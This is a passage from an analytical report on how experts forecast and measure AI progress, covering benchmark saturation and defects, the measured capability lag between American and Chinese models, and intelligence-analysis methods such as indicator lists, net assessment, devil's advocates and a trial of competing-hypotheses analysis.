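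As a reader's comment under that post shows, the 33 percent is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the leading models had solved one each and three between them. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and the best of several such models would do so somewhat more often. The experts' forecast for 2026 was certainly too low, since the question asked for the best score, but it is much less certain how far they had misjudged the models' ability.

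Another of the panel's forecasts looked too low before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task, measured in the time a human expert would need, the best model could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert expected an increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4. On May 8, METR, which makes these measurements, added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that over 80 percent of the expected gain had arrived with more than seven months to go. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, experts had also raised their forecasts by 0.2 levels since 2025, and superforecasters by 0.4. Nordhaus's test for slow updating needs a series of revisions, so it cannot be applied to this single one.

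### Forecasts that ran ahead

Some experts have instead been too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

More recently, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about what would happen in 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

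| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

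Even this group of enthusiasts underestimated three of the six, including revenue by a wide margin. But they overestimated public concern and bug-fixing, and were almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Low forecasts are therefore common but not universal among people who follow AI, and the results depend heavily on who answers the survey.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to grade, because nobody knows yet whether they are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the researchers had learned from recent progress or returned to an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, which, if it continued, would keep the predicted date from ever arriving.

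None of these forecasts measures the AI effect directly, because a person can underestimate what AI will achieve and still give the result full credit, or predict the result correctly and later decide that it proves nothing.

### Two tests, from near zero to nearly full marks

The standards for judging AI can rise as models improve. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in November 2024, the best model had solved 2 percent of the problems. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 solved about 25 percent. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems.

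ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. Players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's 2026 reports give scores from March to September. When the test was released in March, no leading model could reach 1 percent. The Tier 4 scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

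| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions | Information per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | Original 50 problems | 0.05 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 | 0.02 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | | 0.005 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | | 0.21 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness | 0.23 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness | 0.001 |

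The last column is the share of problems solved multiplied by the share failed. In a common model of test scores, with problems of equal difficulty, this number is proportional to how much information each problem gives about ability. It peaks at 0.25, when an AI solves half the problems. A test on which every AI scores near zero gives almost as little information about which is better as one they have all finished. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, when it had lasted about 14 months.

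The first and last Tier 4 scores come from different problem sets, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably raised scores, since a correct solution is marked as a failure when the answer key is wrong. But if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable as written, a model that scored 5 percent in 2025 would have scored only about 9 percent on a sound set. Nearly all of the rise to 97.6 percent must therefore have another cause.

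The test conditions matter far more for ARC-AGI-3. A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. On the same day in September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second one. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models' scores, because the second harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of play. An official who read that the best score had risen from 30 percent in July to 99.9 percent in September could mistake the whole rise for progress by the models, when more than half of it came from the change of harness. The test is still informative when models use the standard harness.

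ARC-AGI-3 also replaced earlier tests in the same series. On the first, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, and o3 scored 87.5 percent that December. By March 2026, the best models were scoring near zero again, this time on ARC-AGI-3. A series of tests works like a shifting baseline, because anyone who follows only the newest and hardest test will keep reading that AI can hardly do it.

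### Discounts and defects

People may move a standard because a machine has met it, discounting the achievement after the fact, or because the test really is defective and keeping it would be a mistake. In practice, the two reasons can sound alike.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs from real projects, had genuine defects. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI's staff audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

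That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the set. In its review of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and doubted that errors explained why scores stopped near 80 percent. The audit makes that explanation more plausible, and the forecasters who said 88 percent may have misjudged the test as much as the models. But models had between them solved 87 percent of the problems, which must include some of the faulty ones. A model that remembers the original programmer's fix could pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. The two defects therefore pushed scores in opposite directions, and nobody can tell exactly how much ability a score of 80.9 percent reflected. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and had an interest in the verdict, but Epoch, which does not sell models, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

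Analysts can best distinguish a real flaw in a test from a tendency to discount a machine's success by writing down, before the result, what a pass would show and what would invalidate it. An objection recorded in advance can't be a reaction to the machine's success. François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, wrote in December 2024 that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the release of ARC-AGI-3 was fair because its designers had found such tasks, and Astra's score of 99.9 percent doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived, because people might still find others.

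Some defects in a test become apparent only after the results are in, as with the faulty bug tests, so a late objection is not always an excuse. It deserves more trust if the critic can demonstrate the fault without mentioning who passed, and applies the same scrutiny to low scores as to high ones. OpenAI's audit met the first condition but did less well on the second, because its staff looked for faulty tests among problems that models often failed, where they would mostly find reasons to raise scores.

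A current dispute shows why critics should also say what result would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a motive to discount the result, but its objection is sound if the question is whether AI matches the best human forecasters today. The objection is irrelevant to how much AI has improved since 2024, because a fixed human score is the right baseline for measuring that. If Good Judgment named a new contest and a margin that would satisfy it, readers would not have to guess at its motive.

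People can abandon a standard even if they wrote it down in advance. Hofstadter had published his view of chess, and he dropped it when Deep Blue's play contradicted it. But because the view was in print, anyone could see which belief had been wrong.

### The same discount, applied to a rival

No study appears to have tested whether intelligence analysts discount a rival's progress in AI. The idea that they might is an inference from the older history of AI and from Heuer's account of how people explain away reports one at a time. It is plausible mainly because analysts can always find good reasons to discount a result. They can suspect that a rival's laboratory trained its model on the test questions, copied a competitor's answers, or used a test setup that inflated its score, and sometimes they will be right.

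Suppose analysts keep a list of 20 tasks that they consider signs of serious AI, and the rival's models master two of them every year. Each year the analysts decide that those two tasks never needed much intelligence and replace them with two harder ones. Every year they can then correctly report that the rival's models can do none of the 20 tasks on the current list, even though after ten years the models have mastered 20 tasks that used to be on it.

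With the original list, the analysts would have seen the count rise from zero to 20. If they then learn that the rival's models had memorized the answers to five of the tasks, they should strike out those five, record why, and report that the rival has mastered the other 15. They should apply the same rule to their own country's models, because striking out tasks only for the rival will make their own country appear to lead.

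## Measurements of the AI gap between the United States and China

News coverage of Chinese AI swung sharply in the second half of 2026, but measurements of the gap between the United States and China changed much less. After the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, headlines included Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By November, Tom's Hardware was running *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

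Researchers often express the gap as a capability lag, the time between one country's best AI model reaching a level of capability and another country's best model reaching it. They compare frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date.

### Readings from 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. In May, CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models, but only on hacking tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

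Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks when each country's models reach a given score. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compares scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The Straits Times published the October figures in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The newest measurement is in *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

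| Date | Chinese model | Yardstick | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Best at each date since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months behind | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber tasks | CAISI |
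| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months behind | UK AISI |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | Score 3% lower | The Straits Times |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months behind | Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 | Best Chinese models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months behind | 80,000 Hours |

For GLM-5.2, CAISI named the American models it resembled, and the lags in the table are the differences between release dates.

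The "six to nine months" figure that circulated in November combines a measurement with a forecast. Epoch's comparison gave a gap of six to seven months. Nine months was an estimate of how wide the gap might become if American companies stopped Chinese laboratories from copying their models' answers. China is six to seven months behind on the latest measurements of general ability, but these may not be independent, because 80,000 Hours could also be relying on Epoch's data.

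Kimi K3's results show how much the measured gap depends on the task. K3 beat the best American models in a ranking of how well they build web pages, which inspired the July headline. A week after its release, British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a set of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers did not convert these results into a gap in months.

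### How a score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same

The October figure is hard to compare with the others because it is a difference in scores. CAISI's method helps explain why. It borrows a formula from school testing:

chance of solving a question = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The result is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability is far below a question's difficulty almost never solves it, a model far above it almost always does, and the score rises fastest in between.

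Suppose every question on a test has a difficulty of 0, and two countries' models each gain 3 units of ability a year. The follower is always eight months, or 2 units, behind.

| Month | Leader's ability | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 points | 8 months |
| 12 | 3 | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 8 months |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 95% | 4 points | 8 months |

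The leader's odds of solving a question are 7.4 times the follower's throughout, so the follower has gained no ground. Their scores have converged because the test is now easy for both models, and anyone who follows the scores will wrongly conclude that the follower has nearly caught up.

The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence shrank similarly, from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The 3 percent gap in October came from scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The invented test can't explain such a small gap at these scores, because when the leader scores 83 percent on that test, the follower scores about 40.

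But real tests mix easy and hard questions. If both models solved the easy 80 percent of a test and the leader solved 17 percent of the hard questions, the leader would score 83.4. A follower eight months behind would solve about 3 percent of the hard questions and score 80.5. The LiveBench scores could therefore be close despite a long lag, or because the models really are close on this kind of task. Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea called their performance "comparable", but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

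The choice of test can matter this much even for the same two models. These are some of CAISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
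| Moving software to another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive, DeepSeek's score partly estimated) | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

A journalist could cite the first row as evidence of near parity or the last as evidence of a commanding American lead. The gaps are widest on tests that GPT-5.5 had not mastered, as expected from the S-shaped curve. Two of those tests were also mostly or wholly unpublished, so DeepSeek had less chance to train on the questions. We cannot tell from CAISI's results how much each explanation contributes.

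In its own test, Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that most of them got everything working, so the test was too easy to show who leads. But Anthropic's Fable 5 used $48.99 of computing, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max used $4.08. A business owner might care more about that difference in cost than about how many months one country lags the other.

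### Why estimates in months disagree

Converting scores into months removes the worst of this problem, but the result still depends on whose tests a researcher uses. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a larger gap than its scores suggested, saying that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Moonshot's choice of tests for K3 was also flattering. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

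Even one organization's estimates may not be comparable over time. CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months in May to about six in July, but some of that improvement may come from a change in tests. The July results don't include a test of abstract reasoning, which was one of DeepSeek's weak areas in May. On the tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking and within about 2 points of it on everything else.

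An analyst's estimate of the gap also depends on when they measure it, because companies improve their public models in jumps. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so China's lag was between three and four months. Chinese models released that November and December scored no higher, so by December 1 the lag had grown to seven and a half months. These dates are rough, because each score has a margin of error of about three points.

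Researchers also have more than one way to convert index points into time. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points. This compares types of model rather than countries. Epoch AI also finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Both figures can be right, because if the leader has just jumped ahead, the follower may match a model only four months old and still score far below the newest one.

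All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government may care more about when the rival will reach the leader's present level. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 7, an 8-point gap means the leader was at the follower's present level about seven months ago, but the follower will need about fourteen months to reach the leader's.

The leader's advantage can also grow while the lag stays the same. When progress is 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. If both countries sped up to 28 points a year and the lag stayed at seven months, the leader would be about 16 points ahead. An agency that reported only the lag would be correct to report no change each year, but its government would not learn that the lead in points had doubled.

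### What public tests miss

Public tests compare released models, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Others suspect that China is keeping its best models private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thinks it "quite possible" that Chinese organizations have excellent private models, but he didn't describe a specific one. Outsiders can see release dates, company announcements and the results of any government tests. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview with its system-level safeguards switched off, but had to download the Chinese models after their release.

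A laboratory can also use its AI to help build the next model. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks this may already be widening the American lead. Outsiders know little about it beyond what companies publish, and usually can't check those claims. If the method works, new models should improve faster, but outsiders would only see this months later, and faster improvement could have other causes.

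Computing power is easier to estimate, because chips are physical goods that companies buy, ship and put in large buildings. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are harder to count. An export license also doesn't mean that the chips were delivered. By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that no H200s had arrived because the Chinese government was steering buyers toward domestic chips.

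In those estimates, China is less far behind than the difference in computing power would suggest. IFP calculates from past trends that 16 times the computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, twice the measured lag. It attributes all of the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation from American models, and none to the other ways followers save effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes several, including gossip, researchers who change jobs, and the knowledge that something can be done at all. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

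The American companies are the main source of evidence about distillation. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny depending on the practice. The number of exchanges does not show how much the three laboratories learned from them, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the laboratories may have used Claude in other ways that nobody tracked. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives training a useful start but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

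The next year may help settle this disagreement. Anthropic says that its new defenses have, on early evidence, cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Chinese models trained from now on should fall further behind if IFP is right and the defenses hold, but the lag should barely change if Beren is right. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider lag could result from either change.

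Military use is the hardest of these to infer from test scores. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little to armed forces that take years to adopt a new technology. Outsiders can look for procurement notices, weapons on display and published research. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on papers from 2024 to 2026, many by researchers tied to the Chinese military or defense industry. Papers show what researchers are working on, but armies may field systems that never appear in print. Armies also announce many projects that they never put into service.

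### What American officials expected

American agencies have published very little about the gap that anyone could check. Their March 2026 threat assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and concludes that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reports that the 2025 assessment used nearly the same words about 2030. These passages describe China's rank and goal but do not include how far behind it was or how fast it was moving, so comparing them does not show how China's position changed between the two years.

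In June 2026 Axios wrote that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". It cited conversations with officials but did not name them or say what the agencies had forecast. The claim may be true, but without a dated forecast nobody outside the government can judge how large the error was. The Japanese example is also weak evidence of a rival's progress, because the system, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, works by passing tasks to other companies' models.

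Some officials sounded more confident. In the same article, President Trump said "we're beating China by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that China was willing to have serious talks about AI because the United States was ahead.

In June, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. By early July he was calling GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", as The Next Web (2026) reports. He may have changed his basis of comparison more than his opinion, because Anthropic had shut off access to its two best models in June due to new export controls, which left the best available American model weaker than the best existing one. Even compared with the available models, he rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI did. He put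 it level with GPT-5.5, which was two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

### The case that Americans overrate China's gains

Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research organization GovAI, argued in December 2026 that American fear of China is no longer based on the evidence. On a visit to Washington, she heard people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then develop AI more slowly and safely. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, people will consider any lead too small.

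Qian thinks the fear survives because people look past the model scores to other supposed Chinese advantages. In her view they mistake plans for achievements, resources for abilities, and striking examples for the general picture. Three of those supposed advantages feed into the making of AI:

- Talent. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
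- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips.
- Data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so both countries' laboratories train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

Her argument about electricity is the most convincing, because it identifies the shortage that limits Chinese laboratories. The figure on talent is less conclusive, because it covers only people who had already moved to the United States. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them now stay there to work.

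The measurements support Qian on general ability. Since 2023 no Chinese model has led Epoch's index, and the latest lag of six to seven months is close to the long-run average. The measurements support her less on hacking. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. It adds that newer American models had since made large jumps that Chinese models might not match, and that its results cover only hacking.

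A small lag can matter even if it never closes. If a model that can break into banks is dangerous in any hands, the concern is how soon the rival gets one, and seven months is soon. A lag that has lasted three years is fairly reassuring if the worry is that China will overtake the United States. Qian mainly addresses the worry about overtaking, and evidence against that does little to ease the worry about China having dangerous models soon.

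Americans have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating Chinese laboratories. A US researcher who follows open models closely admitted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) to going through "some of the same denial" as others and wondering how Chinese laboratories kept doing it. Both errors could be common at the same time among different people.

### How the lead looks from China

Beijing has the reverse problem of judging whether the United States is pulling away. Its intelligence assessments are secret, and the public commentary focuses more on how far China has caught up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the 3 percent figure four days after Bloomberg Intelligence issued it. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) had featured a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford University's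 yearly AI Index, but also reported that the United States had produced more leading models (50 to China's 30) and attracted far more private investment.

Chinese companies have been franker about the gap than state newspapers. In a paper meant for engineers, DeepSeek admitted that it trailed by three to six months, which is the clearest Chinese statement of the gap. The company had less reason than a state newspaper to make China look good, though it also had no reason to exaggerate its lag.

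A Chinese official who relied on LiveBench could miss a growing American lead. A month after the 3 percent figure, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores somewhat, so the 18-point gap does not prove that the lead had grown, but it is hard to reconcile with near parity. An official in Beijing who saw both measurements would have the same reasons as an official in Washington to prefer the more comforting one.

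### If general AI has no arrival date

Many people in both capitals expect the race to end when one side builds AGI. CNAS describes four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and finally both have it. It warns that the phases may blur, because AGI's emergence could be "neither discrete nor observable". A laboratory might pass whatever threshold matters with a model that is only slightly better than its last one and that nobody outside the laboratory has tested.

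A government that plans to act when a rival reaches AGI may therefore never see it happen. CNAS recommends that Washington instead track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. The inputs include computing power, which outsiders can estimate fairly well. Tracking the thresholds requires tests on which the best models can still score higher. Neither approach would show how much a rival's unreleased models were contributing to its own research, which could be where a lead first starts to grow.

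## What has been tried against the problem, and how well it works

Agencies adopted most of their remedies for missed warnings after a particular failure, usually without testing them first. The remedies address different faults, from failing to notice a change to ignoring a correct warning. The best evidence of how well they work comes from a few controlled experiments and forecasting contests. Most of the rest comes from people who used a method and believed in it.

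### Indicator lists and long files

An indicator list contains the steps a rival would have to take, or probably would, before starting a war, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. Analysts compile it in a quiet period and compare later reports with it. That makes it harder for them to keep demanding one more sign, as the analysts did in Jack Davis's story about the 1973 war.

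Cynthia Grabo, who worked with such lists for decades, thought that analysts learned a great deal by compiling one, but that ticking off the items had never produced a warning. She put more faith in a running chronology. The analyst enters each odd development in a few words, with a note on its reliability, under the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived. Grabo wanted political and military events in the same file, along with anomalies that nobody could explain. For slow change, the file also preserves the baseline, so a new analyst can look up what her predecessors saw ten years ago.

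The American lists were better suited to warning of attacks than to tracking slow growth, because their compilers dropped some of the slowest indicators. Grabo cites the start of a program to build many new submarines as a preparation too distant to be useful. It is weak evidence of whether war is coming, but an analyst watching for a shift in naval power would put it near the top of the list.

The evidence for both methods is the experience of Grabo and her colleagues. An indicator list does not guarantee warning. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes an Israeli intelligence officer who heard that SIM cards in Gaza had become active and immediately consulted his indicator model. Hamas, which ruled Gaza, still surprised Israel on October 7, 2023.

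### Comparing both sides over many years

Net assessment compares the two sides in a competition over a long period, including their weaknesses. National Intelligence Estimates leave out this comparison. The Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment in 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. His staff typically chose one contest, collected ten or twenty years of data on both sides, and described where each was gaining, usually without recommending a policy.

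Comparing a rival's forces with the defender's can help analysts correct an exaggerated threat as well as notice a neglected one. Suppose a rival's submarine fleet grows from 20 to 40 over a decade, while better sonar raises the share of those submarines the defender can detect from 30 to 70 percent. The number likely to escape detection falls from 14 to 12. An estimate that covered only the rival would include the doubling of its fleet but miss this decline.

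Most of the office's work is still classified, so outsiders can't assess its record. Its admirers point to successes such as Marshall's argument in the 1970s that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet defense burden, and the CIA did raise its estimate in 1976. But one correct judgment is little evidence of how often the method works, and a net assessment can still use the wrong measure, as the Admiralty did when it counted battleships. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to disband the office and draw up a plan for rebuilding it.

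### Writing an estimate without the last one

Grabo mentions the term "pride of previous position" for analysts' reluctance to change a view they have put in print. An agency could avoid both this reluctance and anchoring by having a second team write an estimate without seeing the old one.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions with numerical answers, then asked them again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. When the second guess came three weeks later, averaging helped about a third as much as adding another person's guess would have. When it came immediately, averaging helped only about a tenth as much, presumably because people still remembered their first answer.

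The benefit of averaging a fresh estimate with the old one depends on how independent they are. If both have the same typical error and their errors are unrelated, the average's typical error is about 29 percent smaller. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both teams use the same satellite, the reduction is only about 13 percent. Replacing the old estimate with the fresh one brings no such gain. It also discards whatever the old estimate got right, and an official may mistake the difference between the two teams for a change in the rival.

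The sensible procedure is therefore to finish the fresh estimate before opening the old one, then explain the difference before combining them. Both teams also need a neutral question, which Team B did not have. This procedure takes little work, but the evidence for it comes from general-knowledge questions rather than trials with intelligence estimates.

### Paid dissenters and red teams

After the surprise attack of 1973, an investigating committee recommended that Israeli military intelligence make dissent a formal part of its work. In 1974, according to Al Majalla, military intelligence created a department, often called the devil's advocate, to check and contradict the assessments of other branches. The department is meant to challenge the kind of shared conception that Ephraim Kam described.

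The department did dissent before the Hamas attack, but Israel's leaders did not change course. Its head warned four times in three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a television report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. A sergeant in signals intelligence was more specific, and wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas's attack plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to a report by IDA, an American defense research institute.

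Part of the difficulty, as Betts foresaw, is that constant objections become a ritual. If the main assessment is right 19 times out of 20, a unit that always contradicts it will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Officials who learn to ignore the unit will usually be right, but they will also ignore it on the one occasion when it is right. Four warnings in three weeks should have been stronger evidence than a routine objection, if the unit did not normally warn that often. But this case alone is not enough to judge how useful the unit was over fifty years, because that also depends on how often its earlier dissents were right.

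Laboratory evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate tended to make better decisions than groups that simply took an expert's advice. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more and better solutions than one who played the part. This suggests that an agency would do better to protect an analyst like the sergeant than to appoint someone to imitate her, although protecting her would not have made the lieutenant colonel believe her.

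A red team has the narrower task of playing the rival. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose giving scientists and engineers the limits a competitor faces, such as a shortage of advanced chips, and having them work out in the laboratory how they would reach the goal anyway. The exercise is meant to counter mirror imaging, but they warn that it fails when the players know too little about the rival and end up playing themselves. They also cite no trials. In computer security, a red team learns within days whether it can break in, but a team imagining a Chinese laboratory's next model may wait a year to find out whether its prediction was right, and may never learn whether its reasoning was sound.

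### A trial with working analysts

The analysis of competing hypotheses, the best-known structured technique, has been properly tested. Richards Heuer designed it to stop analysts from favoring the explanation they already believed. Analysts draw a grid with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, mark which evidence contradicts which explanation, and choose the explanation with the fewest contradictions.

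In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization to half a day's training in the technique or to none. The analysts, who had about 14 months' experience on average, had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given 12 facts about him, figures for how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes's rule, the most probable tribe had a 46 percent chance of being correct and the next had 31 percent.

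| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence by a consistent rule, where this could be judged | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |

The technique did not noticeably improve accuracy, which was 36 percent with it and 33 percent without it. With so few analysts, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29, so it doesn't prove that the technique is useless. Trained analysts also made less use of population shares. This is more worrying, because the technique has no step for prior probabilities, and an analyst who leaves them out ignores how things stood before the latest evidence. Only five of the trained analysts relied solely on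 contradictory evidence, as the technique requires, so the experiment tested it as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

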